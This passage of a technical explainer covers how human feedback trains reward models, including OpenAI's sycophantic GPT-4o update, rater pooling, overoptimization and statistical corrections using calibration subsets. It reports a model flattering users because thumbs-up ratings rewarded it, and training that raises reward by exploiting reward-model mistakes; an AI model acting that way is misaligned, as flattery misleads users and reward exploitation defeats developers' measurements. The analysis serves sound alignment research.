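OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, and that the update had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A small change in the signals' weights can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores the candid café answer 0.3 points above the flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. If the main signal has 80 percent of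 the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.04 points, but if the main signal's share falls to 70 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.09.

OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It says several changes that had looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together. It also says the model's memory of past chats sometimes made the flattery worse.

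OpenAI's tests before release had not stopped the update. The new model scored well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the user trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices, so it rewarded the same quality that the training had and could not reveal the bias. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a long time talking to each new model, had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company went with the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

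Here a few testers paying close attention noticed something that didn't show up in a larger number of quick ratings. This is only one case, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often such testers raise false alarms, but it is a good reason to take an in-depth study seriously when it contradicts the ratings.

OpenAI has since changed its process. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later statement, OpenAI added tests for flattery to the release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, gives OpenAI's figures for a later model, GPT-5. In targeted tests, the share of flattering answers fell from 14.5 percent for GPT-4o to under 6 percent. In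 early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among subscribers. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find ChatGPT as flattering as ever, although the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise.

### Pooling raters who differ

A reward model can also go wrong when every rater belongs to the target population and answers carefully. Suppose, in another invented case, that 80 percent of raters favour answer A by 1 unit and 20 percent favour answer B by 6 units. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone in the larger group picks A with probability 0.731, and someone in the smaller group with probability 0.002. Together they pick A with probability

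$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.002 = 0.585$$

A reward model fitted to these choices scores A higher than B by ln(0.585/0.415), or 0.34. But the average preference is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4, which favours B.

This happens because once people are almost certain to pick an option, preferring it more strongly barely changes how often they pick it. If the smaller group favoured B by only 3 units, the average preference would favour A by 0.2 units, but the pooled probability of picking A would rise only from 0.585 to 0.594.

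*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example of how this could hurt people. A chatbot that helps students apply to college asks its users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, US government aid for students from poor families. Most users are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. The majority gain a little, while poorer students may never learn how they could pay for college. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for information, such as the user's income in this example, that affects the choice but that the reward model never receives.

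They prove that with enough data, and with every pair of answers compared equally often, a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. This has an odd consequence for the original café clicks, 60 percent of which went to flattery. Suppose the developer adds a third, harsh answer that calls the plan hopeless. Those who like flattery rank the answers flattering, candid, harsh, while the other 40 percent rank them candid, harsh, flattering.

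| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 60 percent against candid, 60 percent against harsh | 60 percent |
| Candid | 40 percent against flattering, 100 percent against harsh | 70 percent |
| Harsh | 40 percent against flattering, 0 percent against candid | 20 percent |

The candid answer now gets the highest score, although the same 60 percent of raters still prefer flattery to it. The result changed only because the set of answers being compared changed. Raters could also exploit the rule. If everyone who likes flattery claimed to prefer the harsh answer to the candid one, the candid answer's average would drop to 40 percent and flattery would win again.

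Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the pooled ranking matches the average preference if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer, as random misjudgments might. The match fails when some answers divide people far more than others do. In general, no method can recover the average preference from choices alone, because choices don't show how strong each preference is. Response times can supply some of that missing information. The average also isn't always the right goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that serving the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous. A developer who adds up strengths also has to assume that one person's 6 units mean the same as another's.

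To detect hidden differences, they train a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. One version describes the range by a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and predicts choices with

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. An answer that wins some comparisons easily and loses others for no reason visible in the text gets a wide range. The model's $r^2$ is the share of all variation in scores that the text explains, so a low value suggests that something unrecorded is affecting the choices.

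They tested this on Anthropic's early feedback data, in which raters picked the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They hid from the model which criterion the raters had used. They also measured how often an ordinary reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

| Training data | $r^2$ | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
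|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 52 percent | 73 percent |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 4 percent | 50 percent |
| Both, pooled | 0.53 | 25 percent | 68 percent |

The $r^2$ fell when the researchers pooled the two kinds of data, as it should. The ranges were also useful for safety. When another version of the model scored each answer by the bottom of its range, it rated the harmful answer higher only 13 percent of the time, with 66 percent accuracy on helpfulness. That cautious rule suits jailbreaks, where one side's objection should be enough to reject an answer. It would help less with the café, because some people object strongly to flattery and others to bluntness, so both answers might score badly.

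The model also infers the ranges from choices, by assuming a shape for the distribution, so the ranges have the same limit on what choices can reveal. A wide range is best treated as a reason to look at the answer and ask a few raters why they disagree. In the pooled case above, it could lead a developer to the 20 percent who care six times as much.

### What a reward model learns from a few people

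An in-depth study can measure each judgment well and still mislead a reward model. The model learns which features the preferred answers share, then uses them to score answers on thousands of subjects the study never covered. With few prompts, several explanations of why people preferred those answers fit the data equally well.

Suppose the candid answer is the shorter one on all ten prompts in a lab study. People care only about candour and choose the candid answer 88 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2 in the reward model. The model can fit these choices by giving 2 points for candour, 2 for brevity, or 1 for each. Training methods that favour small weights will give 1 for each. On a new prompt where the candid answer is longer, the two points cancel out and the model predicts an even split, although people would still choose the candid answer 88 percent of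 the time. Adding a few prompts with longer candid answers would help, but having a thousand more participants judge the same ten prompts would not.

Using few raters causes a different problem. Suppose the rate at which people choose candour varies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Five raters who judge 2,000 pairs each produce 10,000 comparisons, but their average rate will typically differ from the population's by about 9 points. With 500 raters judging 20 pairs each, the error is about 1 point. The five raters' preferences also recur across thousands of prompts, so the reward model learns them as a general rule about good answers. Large-scale datasets can have this weakness too, as with Anthropic's early comparisons, which came from 115 annotators.

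The experiment by Ali and colleagues partly measures how far a few people's views can spread. Only 138 of their participants were Black, and each participant rated five answers, so the comparison between Black and White raters used at most 690 ratings from each group for emotional awareness. This was enough to produce a measurable difference averaged over seven models. Training also affected a quality that those ratings didn't cover, as models trained only on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings also became less toxic, by roughly 0.15.

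It is less clear that the difference between the two groups' models comes from ethnicity. The reported p-value of 0.001 accounts for variation between the seven models, but all seven learned from the same raters. A different 138 people might have produced a different gap, especially since agreement within each group was low (0.44 among Black raters and 0.35 among White raters, where 1 is perfect). Splitting one group at random and training a model on each half would show how much models differ just because different people rated the answers.

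Developers can run a similar check on any reward model by testing it on people who supplied none of its training data. The usual test sets aside some pairs at random, so the same raters appear in both the training and test data, which hides how much the model relies on their personal taste. If the model predicts 75 percent of choices by those raters but only 65 percent of choices by new ones on comparable prompts, much of what it learned was the original raters' taste. Developers can also set aside whole topics to test whether the model learned rules that hold only on the study's prompts.

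### Why training enlarges small errors

The effect of a reward model's error on the language model grows exponentially with the size of the error, because training multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model gives an undeserved 0.3 points for a compliment, training multiplies the odds of including one by $e^3$, or about 20.

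The same calculation shows what the café crowd's bias would do to a model that starts out writing both answers equally often, if training reaches the exact solution:

| | Picks for the candid answer | Score difference in its favour | How often the trained model is candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | 60 percent | 0.41 | 98 percent |
| Lab's average result | 65 percent | 0.62 | 99.8 percent |
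| Crowd | 48 percent | −0.08 | 31 percent |

A 12-point error in the picks produced a 67-point difference in behaviour. The lab's 5-point error has almost no effect because it doesn't change the winner. An error matters most when it moves a result across the 50 percent line, so developers should check close contests first. A higher $\beta$ reduces the damage but also weakens everything useful the model learns from feedback.

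Even errors that average out to zero do harm, because training favors answers with high scores. Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good answers, and the reward model's scores are wrong by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the highest-scoring answer will seem 1.25 points better than it is, so the reward model would predict that it beats a typical answer 78 percent of the time. With 10,000 answers, the average overestimate rises to 1.9 points, so searching harder for high scores during training selects answers that the reward model has overrated by more.

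The search also leads to unusual answers, on which the reward model has had little human feedback. Nobody in the café study saw an answer with five compliments, so the data doesn't show that people would find it ridiculous. If one compliment raised the score, the reward model may well give five an even higher score.

The score rises whether the answers are improving or just exploiting the reward model's mistakes. In the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, satisfaction ratings likewise rose while the shoppers' real results got worse. A developer therefore needs a separate measurement during training. People whose judgments play no part in the training can regularly compare the newest version's answers with the starting model's, with enough time to read them properly. If the score keeps rising but these people stop preferring the newer versions, the developer should go back to an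 earlier version and look at what the later answers have in common.

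## Drawing a calibration subset and deciding its size

A few hundred careful judgments can improve thousands of quick ones. Which errors they correct depends on whether a developer collects them before the quick ones, uses them afterwards on contested items, or applies them to a random sample of the data.

Holding the in-depth sessions before the large-scale rating improves the questions, because interviews can reveal misunderstandings before 10,000 people share them. But these early sessions don't show how often a hurried rater still picks the friendlier answer, because the developer has no careful judgment to compare with the rater's choice.

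A developer who starts with large-scale ratings can reserve careful judgments for items on which raters disagree or a reward model is unsure. Each session then corrects many wrong labels, but leaves in the mistakes that nearly all raters make. The developer can instead draw a calibration subset, a random sample of the data, and measure it again with careful judgments. This corrects fewer labels directly, but the average gap between the two measurements (the correction term) applies to the whole data set.

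Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10,000 pairs of answers have one quick label each. Of the labels on the 1,000 contested pairs, 30 percent are wrong. On the other 9,000 pairs, 10 percent are wrong because hurried raters are swayed by the same compliments. Rechecking all the contested pairs fixes 300 labels and leaves 900 wrong. A developer who took those pairs as typical would also estimate 3,000 errors in the original data instead of 1,200. Rechecking 1,000 random pairs fixes only about 120 labels, but it shows that about 12 percent of all labels are wrong, and in which direction.

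### Sending people only the hard items

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested the contested-items plan with an AI model in place of the crowd. GPT-4o labelled every pair in two public data sets (Anthropic's early comparisons and a collection of Reddit post summaries). The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to score the same pairs. The chosen answer scores well above the rejected one when the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data, but the gap is small or negative when it doesn't.

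The researchers sorted the pairs by this gap. They reversed the labels of the lowest pairs without asking anyone, used human labels for the next lowest, and left out many of the doubtful pairs in the middle. They then counted each human label four times, trained a new reward model, and repeated the process over several rounds.

With human labels for 6 percent of Anthropic's comparisons, accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7 to 89.6 percent. With labels for 7 percent of the summary comparisons, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 percent. Each of these labels added about 16 times as much accuracy as a randomly placed one on Anthropic's data, and about 5 times as much on the summaries.

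These results probably overstate how well the method works. Xu and colleagues considered many of the data sets' original human labels mistaken. They trained a reward model on all the labels, reversed those that contradicted its predictions (25 percent in one data set and 20 percent in the other), and treated the resulting labels as correct. Labels that already fit one reward model are easier for another to find and learn. Reversing labels could also change honest ones from people with unusual tastes. Xu and colleagues defend the step by showing that models trained on the reversed labels won more comparisons against a baseline (55.7 percent against 51.0 on Anthropic's data), but an AI model judged those comparisons.

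The method also relies on the AI model being right about the pairs that look easy. Xu and colleagues check this with less than 0.1 percent of the data, at most about 160 of Anthropic's 161,000 pairs. That is enough to notice if half the labels are wrong, but too few to measure a bias that affects one kind of answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that general-purpose models chose flattering answers far more often than people did. If the labelling model has that bias, many of its mistakes will be near the top of the list, where people check almost none of the pairs.

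The plan is still reasonable for cleaning training data when a correct label exists and the mistakes are mostly in the doubtful cases, but a developer can't use it to find out whether those conditions hold.

### Two-phase sampling

Statisticians have long used random subsets for this purpose in two-phase sampling, where researchers collect cheap data on everyone and then better data on some. *Two-phase analysis and study design for survival models with error-prone exposures* (Han, Lumley and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as widely used in medical studies on a limited budget.

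*Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (Shaw and Shepherd, 2026) gives an example from a hospital's electronic records of 10,335 mothers and their children. A research nurse read the full charts of 996 of these pairs. The records were wrong about childhood asthma in 10.4 percent of cases, and only 57 percent of the children they listed as asthmatic had asthma. They were wrong about obesity in 0.6 percent of cases. Researchers could not have estimated these error rates from the records alone, however many they had.

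A simulation in *A general, simple, robust method to account for measurement error* (Kremers, 2021) shows how much a subset can help. All 4,000 simulated people had error-prone data, and 400 of them also had correct data. In one scenario, 95 percent confidence intervals based only on the error-prone data contained the true value at most 3.2 percent of the time. Intervals based on both kinds of data contained it about 95 percent of the time.

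Both examples assume that the second measurement is correct. Shaw and Shepherd call the re-measured group a validation subset in that case, and a calibration subset if the better measurement still has random error but is right on average. Nutrition research uses calibration subsets because people misremember what they eat, and some blood or urine tests measure intake with only random error.

An in-depth study can supply a calibration subset at best, because no one can look up a person's considered view of the café answers as a nurse can look up a diagnosis in a chart. The same person might answer differently on another day, but this does little harm beyond the slight pull towards 50 percent that random answers cause. A supervisor whose manner favours candour could do more harm. If that manner raises the result of the sessions by 3 points, the corrected result will be 63 percent instead of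 60, however many sessions the developer runs.

Nutrition researchers face the same problem when their reference is another imperfect record, such as a food diary. The *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* recommends always adding sensitivity analyses in such cases, which recalculate the result under different assumptions. For the café, a developer could report what the answer would be if the sessions were 3 points too high or too low.

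### Choosing whom and what to measure again

The thing to measure twice is one person's judgment of one pair of answers. Suppose the developer instead recruits 200 new people for careful sessions on the café pair. Their answers give an estimate, but the 10,000 clicks add no precision to it, because one person's click says nothing about another person's considered view. (If the study covers many pairs, new people are of some use, since pairs that attract more careful votes for candour will tend to attract more clicks for it.)

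One session can cover several pairs, since much of the cost is in getting the person there, but further judgments from one person add less information than judgments from new people. Spreading the sessions over many pairs usually works better than measuring a few pairs repeatedly. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested this on three collections of conversations in which several people had labelled the emotions. The first extra label on an item improved predictions about the panel's labels roughly three times as much as the second, and spreading a fixed budget over more items saved money in all 15 settings. The paper warns against treating this as a universal rule.

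People should click before the in-depth session, in the ordinary setting, because after an hour spent discussing the rent question their clicks would no longer resemble everyone else's. The developer should also choose the subset only after collecting the clicks, since people who expect a session may click more carefully. The developer can still tell everyone beforehand that some of them will be invited. Leaving several days between the click and the session also helps, because people who remember their click may defend it, which would hide part of the error.

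Shaw and Shepherd advise choosing records at random rather than by convenience. People who volunteer for a long session may be unusually patient and may already have rated carefully. The developer therefore has to draw names at random and pay enough that nearly everyone accepts. Even then, the developer can use a subset of the crowd only to correct errors in the crowd's ratings, not bias in who was in the crowd.

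### Oversampling and weighting back

Random selection doesn't require equal chances. If fast clicks are more often wrong, the developer can recheck more of them, as long as the calculation allows for it. In this invented version of the café crowd, some people who clicked on flattery would choose candour on reflection, and nobody would switch the other way:

| | Fast clicks | Slow clicks |
|---|---|---|
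| Number in the crowd | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Careful sessions | 100 | 100 |
| People who switch to candour | 26 | 6 |
| Clicks that each session represents | 30 | 70 |

A simple average over the sessions gives 32 switches in 200, or 16 percent. This is too high because fast clickers make up half the subset but only 30 percent of the crowd. Weighting each session by the number of clicks it represents gives 26 × 30 + 6 × 70 = 1,200 switches in 10,000, or 12 percent, which is the gap between the crowd's 48 percent and the true 60 percent.

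*Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* shows that analysing an unrepresentative subset by itself can understate an association. The association between fat around the organs and insulin resistance was 27 percent in the full data and 26 percent in a random subset, but 20 percent in a subset spread evenly over groups and 18 percent in one made up of people with extreme values.

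How heavily to sample each group depends on where the errors are. Neyman allocation makes the number of sessions in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its errors. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar rule for single items, which makes the chance of rechecking an item proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. Applied to the table, this second rule gives 94 fast and 106 slow clicks, close to the even split.

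With 200 sessions, the even split reduces the typical error in the correction term only modestly, from 2.3 points when the developer ignores speed to 2.1 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues found something similar in real data, in a test where the expensive rater was a human checking whether a system's answers were correct and backed by a source. Choosing items by expected error did only slightly better than rechecking all items at the same rate. It helped more when easy and hard items differed sharply and the developer could tell them apart.

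*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes software for such sampling, points out that a poor guess about where the errors are makes the estimate less precise but not biased, because the weights come from the actual chances of selection. Weighting can't correct for a group with no chance of selection. *Two-Phase Validation Sampling via Principal Components to Improve Efficiency in Multi-Model Estimation* (Lotspeich and Manschot, 2026) notes that methods which model the missing measurements allow such gaps, but the result then depends on the model being right about people nobody checked. Very small chances are also risky, because if a click has one chance in 1,000 of a recheck, a single unexpected error among such clicks counts as 1,000 errors.

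### Splitting the budget

The best number of sessions depends on prices and on how well a click predicts the same person's careful answer. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two answers, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the careful answers, $N$ the number of people who click, and $n$ the number who also attend a session. The part of the careful answer that the click predicts accounts for $r^2$ of the variance, and all $N$ clicks help to estimate it. Only the $n$ sessions help with the rest. The variance of the combined estimate is therefore

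$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{r^2}{N} + \frac{1-r^2}{n}\right)$$

If a click costs $c$ and a session costs $C$, the budget is $cN + Cn$. The best split is the one at which another dollar reduces the variance equally whether it buys clicks or sessions. An extra dollar of clicks reduces it in proportion to $r^2/(cN^2)$, and an extra dollar of sessions in proportion to $(1-r^2)/(Cn^2)$. Setting these equal gives

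$$\frac{n}{N} = \frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\frac{c}{C}}$$

Spending the whole budget $B$ on sessions would buy $B/C$ of them, with a variance of $\sigma^2 C/B$. Compared with that, the best split multiplies the variance by

$$\left(\sqrt{1-r^2} + r\sqrt{\frac{c}{C}}\right)^2$$

*Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for dividing a budget between labelled and unlabelled data.

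Suppose a click costs 60 cents, a shorter session than the earlier one costs 60 dollars, and the developer has 12,000 dollars. If 60 percent of people prefer candour on reflection, the formulas give these plans:

| Correlation | Clicks | Sessions | Variance compared with sessions only | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions only | 0 | 200 | 1 | 3.5 points |
| 0.3 | 610 | 194 | 0.97 | 3.4 points |
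| 0.6 | 1,395 | 186 | 0.74 | 3.0 points |
| 0.9 | 3,423 | 166 | 0.28 | 1.8 points |

Sessions take most of the money in every row, 93 percent of it at a correlation of 0.6 and 83 percent at 0.9. A small share of the budget buys enough clicks to get nearly all of their benefit. Below a correlation of about 0.20, clicks aren't worth buying. The earlier prices of 1 dollar and 150 dollars hardly change the results, giving 0.72 instead of 0.74 at a correlation of 0.6, and 0.26 instead of 0.28 at 0.9.

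The developer has to estimate the correlation from a pilot. Angelopoulos and colleagues had the expensive rater label the first 200 items for this purpose, and Han and colleagues use a pilot to decide whom to measure in a second wave. A rough estimate is enough, because planning for a correlation of 0.6 when it is really 0.9 gives a typical error of 2.0 points instead of 1.8, and planning for 0.9 when it is really 0.6 gives 3.1 instead of 3.0.

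In a test on Chatbot Arena comparisons of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed about 40 percent of the usual budget to reach a typical error of 5 points. But both raters were AI models, and the cheaper one had been trained on the more expensive one's verdicts on other comparisons. Hurried people's ratings are unlikely to predict careful people's ratings as well. The savings were also smaller when the researchers had to run a pilot first instead of using estimates from similar data.

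The formula minimises the error of one average. A developer training a reward model needs clicks on thousands of prompts anyway, so they only have to decide how many sessions to add. If the bias differs between young and old users, or between money and health questions, each group also needs enough sessions to estimate its own correction.

### How many sessions clicks can save

Even if clicks were free, the variance would still be $1-r^2$ times what the sessions alone would give. Adding clicks can therefore make each session worth at most $1/(1-r^2)$ sessions without clicks, which is 1.6 at a correlation $r$ of 0.6 and 5.3 at 0.9. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no judgments, no unbiased method that uses only the two sets of verdicts and a random subset can do better.

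They focus on AI models that judge other models. They prove that if a judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it judges, the squared correlation can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge flags all 10 wrong answers but also 10 correct ones. The judge is right 90 percent of the time, but half of the answers it flags are correct. The squared correlation is 0.44, so each human label used with the judge is worth at most 1.8 labels used without it.

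Dorner and colleagues checked this on a multiple-choice knowledge test and a set of chatbot comparisons. With yes-or-no verdicts, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The researchers expect larger savings on tasks where judging an answer is far easier than producing one.

They add that the results apply to crowdworkers too. This is clearly true of the general limit, which doesn't depend on who makes the cheap judgment. The factor of two is harder to apply to preferences. When people compare two answers, the share who prefer one of them on reflection takes the place of the model's accuracy. That share is 60 percent for the café pair, so the proof applies only if clicks match careful answers no more than 60 percent of the time, which is barely better than chance.

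The crowd's 48 percent is compatible with very different limits on what each session is worth. If a fifth of those who prefer candour click on flattery and nobody makes the opposite error, clicks match careful answers 88 percent of the time, the correlation is 0.78, and the limit is 2.6. If instead 30 percent of those who prefer candour click on flattery and 15 percent of those who prefer flattery click on candour, the clicks still come to 48 percent, but the correlation is only 0.54 and the limit is 1.4.

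This greatly affects how many sessions a developer needs. Without any clicks, it would take 600 sessions to get the typical error down to 2 points. With the crowd's 10,000 clicks already collected, it would take about 240 sessions in the first case and about 430 in the second. Until a pilot has measured the correlation, it is safer to plan for the larger number.

The factor of two matters more for lopsided questions. If 95 percent of people prefer one answer on reflection, clicks would have to match careful answers more than 95 percent of the time to cut the number of sessions by more than half. Even high agreement doesn't guarantee a saving. Suppose 95 percent of clicks also go to the popular answer, but regardless of what each person thinks. They would match the careful answers 90.5 percent of the time and save no sessions, so a pilot should report the correlation as well as the rate of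 agreement.

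## Correcting a large data set with the calibration subset

To correct the café crowd's result, the developer invites 300 people, chosen at random from the 10,000 who clicked, to an in-depth session, and all 300 come. (These numbers are also invented.) Candour got 48 percent of the clicks, both in the whole crowd and among the 300. In the sessions, 33 of the 300 switch from flattery to candour and nobody switches the other way, which raises candour's share by 11 percentage points. Adding that to the crowd's 48 percent gives 59 percent, so candour now wins.

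### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians call this calculation prediction-powered inference, because the cheap data are usually an AI model's predictions. The name dates from 2023, but Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, trace the idea to survey methods from the 1970s. With $x$ for a click and $y$ for a careful answer (1 for candour, 0 for flattery), the formula is

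$$\text{estimate} = \bar x_{\text{crowd}} + (\bar y_{\text{subset}} - \bar x_{\text{subset}})$$

The term in brackets is the correction. If the subset is random and the careful answers are right on average, the estimate is also right on average, however inaccurate the clicks are.

The clicks correct for luck in who ended up in the subset. In this case the 300 careful answers give the same 59 percent on their own (177 of 300). But had 153 of the 300 clicked on candour instead of 144, and the same number switched, the sessions alone would have given 62 percent. The developer could have seen from the clicks that this group chose candour 3 points more often than the crowd, and the formula would still have given 59 percent.

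The corrected estimate is more precise than one from the sessions alone. Its standard error (the typical error due to chance) is 1.9 points, which combines 1.8 from the correction term and 0.5 from the crowd's average. The sessions alone have a standard error of 2.8, and it would take nearly 700 of them to reach 1.9. The corrected estimate's 95 percent interval runs from 55 to 63 percent and, unlike the crowd's, includes the true value of 60 percent.

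The developer might instead pool all the data, giving each of the 300 careful answers the same weight as each of the 10,000 clicks. That gives 48.3 percent, which still favors flattery. Pooling leaves nearly all of the bias in place, and more clicks would move the result closer to 48 percent.

### A weight for poor clicks

In a second version of the example, 111 of the 300 people change their minds, 72 towards candour and 39 towards flattery. The net shift is again 33 people, so the estimate is still 59 percent. But the individual differences now vary much more, so the standard error rises to 3.5 points. The developer would have got a more precise estimate from the 300 careful answers alone, without the 10,000 clicks.

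A weight $\lambda$ on the clicks prevents most of this harm:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar y_{\text{subset}} + \lambda\,(\bar x_{\text{crowd}} - \bar x_{\text{subset}})$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the same formula as before, and with $\lambda = 0$ the crowd's clicks have no effect. Any fixed weight gives the right answer on average, because a random subset's clicks match the crowd's on average, so the bracketed term averages zero. The weight affects only the precision, which is highest when $\lambda$ equals the covariance of clicks and careful answers divided by the variance of the clicks.

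For yes-or-no answers, the best weight has a simple meaning. Take the share of people who choose candour on reflection among those who clicked on candour, and subtract the same share among those who clicked on flattery:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on candour and chose it on reflection | 144 of 144 (100 percent) | 105 of 144 (73 percent) |
| Clicked on flattery but chose candour on reflection | 33 of 156 (21 percent) | 72 of 156 (46 percent) |
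| Best weight | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Standard error, sessions only | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Standard error, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Standard error, best weight | 1.7 points | 2.7 points |

When the best weight is below one half, the unweighted correction is worse than ignoring the crowd's ratings. In the second version, even the best weight barely improves the estimate, because a click poorly predicts what the same person will think after an hour.

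The developer has to estimate the weight from the same 300 people, which adds some error. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the weighted estimate can be worse than the careful answers alone unless the correlation between the two kinds of answer exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of careful answers. For normally distributed data, the threshold is roughly one over the square root of that number, or 0.06 with 300 sessions and 0.22 with 20. A developer with only 20 sessions should therefore probably leave out clicks that correlate weakly with the careful answers.

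### Regression calibration

Medical researchers use a related method, regression calibration, which replaces each quick measurement with the best estimate of what a careful one would show. In the first version of the café example, everyone who clicked on candour counts as 1. Everyone who clicked on flattery counts as 0.21, because 21 percent of such people in the calibration subset switched to candour. The average over the crowd is 0.48 × 1 + 0.52 × 0.21, or 59 percent. For a single average, this is the same calculation as the best-weighted correction.

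Regression calibration is more useful for studying how two things are related when people report both inaccurately. *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure* (Shaw, He and Shepherd, 2018) applies it to diet studies, where people who feel pressure to live healthily may misreport several things at once. These errors can create a false link between the things reported or hide a real one, and biological tests on a subset of participants help to correct them.

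In simulations with 400 people, Shaw and colleagues found clear bias in the uncorrected results. When at least 50 people had a second measurement, the corrected results were generally within about 5 percent of the truth on average, but some bias remained with 25. A developer could have the same problem when testing whether people who say they value honesty also prefer the candid café answer. People in a hurry might give the respectable reply to both questions, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

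These diet studies match the café more closely than most work on AI feedback does, because the same people provide both the cheap and the careful measurements.

### Correcting a training loss

A reward model learns from thousands of different pairs, so correcting one percentage isn't enough. The developer can apply the same correction to the training loss, using averages throughout:

$$\text{loss}(\text{all pairs, quick labels}) + \text{loss}(\text{subset, careful labels}) - \text{loss}(\text{subset, quick labels})$$

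For the café pair alone, minimising this loss has the same effect as replacing 48 percent with 59 percent. The candid answer's score goes from 0.08 below the flattering answer's to 0.36 above it. With the earlier penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), and if training reaches the exact solution, the language model would give the candid answer 97 percent of the time instead of 31 percent.

With many pairs, the correction can also affect pairs that nobody rechecked. If hurried raters are swayed by compliments, the careful and quick labels in the subset will differ mainly where one answer contains a compliment. The last two terms then lower the reward model's score for compliments, and because the model uses the same parameters for every pair, it also scores compliments lower in pairs outside the subset.

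Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, show what this does to individual labels. A pair without a careful label keeps its quick one. A pair with both gets the label

$$\text{quick} + \frac{\text{all pairs}}{\text{carefully labelled pairs}} \times (\text{careful} - \text{quick})$$

With 10,000 pairs and 300 careful labels, the fraction is about 33. If a pair's quick label is 0 and its careful label is 1, its new label is about 33, as though the one correction stood for 33 similar mistakes elsewhere.

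Labels this large can cause problems, because an ordinary label lies between 0 and 1. For a pair with a label of 33, the loss keeps falling without limit as the score difference grows. A large model that can memorise individual pairs might therefore fit a few corrected labels and learn little about compliments. Pham and colleagues put equal numbers of human-labelled and AI-labelled pairs in each training batch, which lowers the fraction to 2. Multiplying both quick-label terms by a weight $\lambda$, as before, also helps.

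### Tests on AI labels

Three papers from 2026 tested corrected losses on preference data. In all three, the cheap labels came from AI models or simulated errors rather than hurried people. Some of the trusted labels also came from AI models, so these experiments are better evidence about the statistical methods than about how people label data.

Xia and colleagues built a known bias into the AI labels for each of three tasks, leaving them in agreement with the trusted labels only 63 to 67 percent of the time. Trusted labels covered 20 percent of the data in the main tests. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained model won against a fixed set of answers, as judged by the model that had supplied the trusted labels:

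| Task | Bias in the AI labels | Plain mixing | Corrected | Trusted labels only, for all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Favours the answer listed first | 83.1 percent | 86.8 percent | 89.9 percent |
| Summaries | Favours longer answers | 71.8 percent | 74.6 percent | 81.6 percent |
| Dialogue | Favours text the labelling model finds likely | 57.0 percent | 59.7 percent | 64.5 percent |

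The correction recovered between 29 and 55 percent of what plain mixing had lost. The trusted labels all came from AI models, not people. A second sentiment model labelled the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the summaries and dialogue. When a different AI model did the judging, the gains on summaries and dialogue were smaller, and the gain on dialogue was within the margin of error. Each result comes from a single training run, so that margin doesn't account for chance differences between runs.

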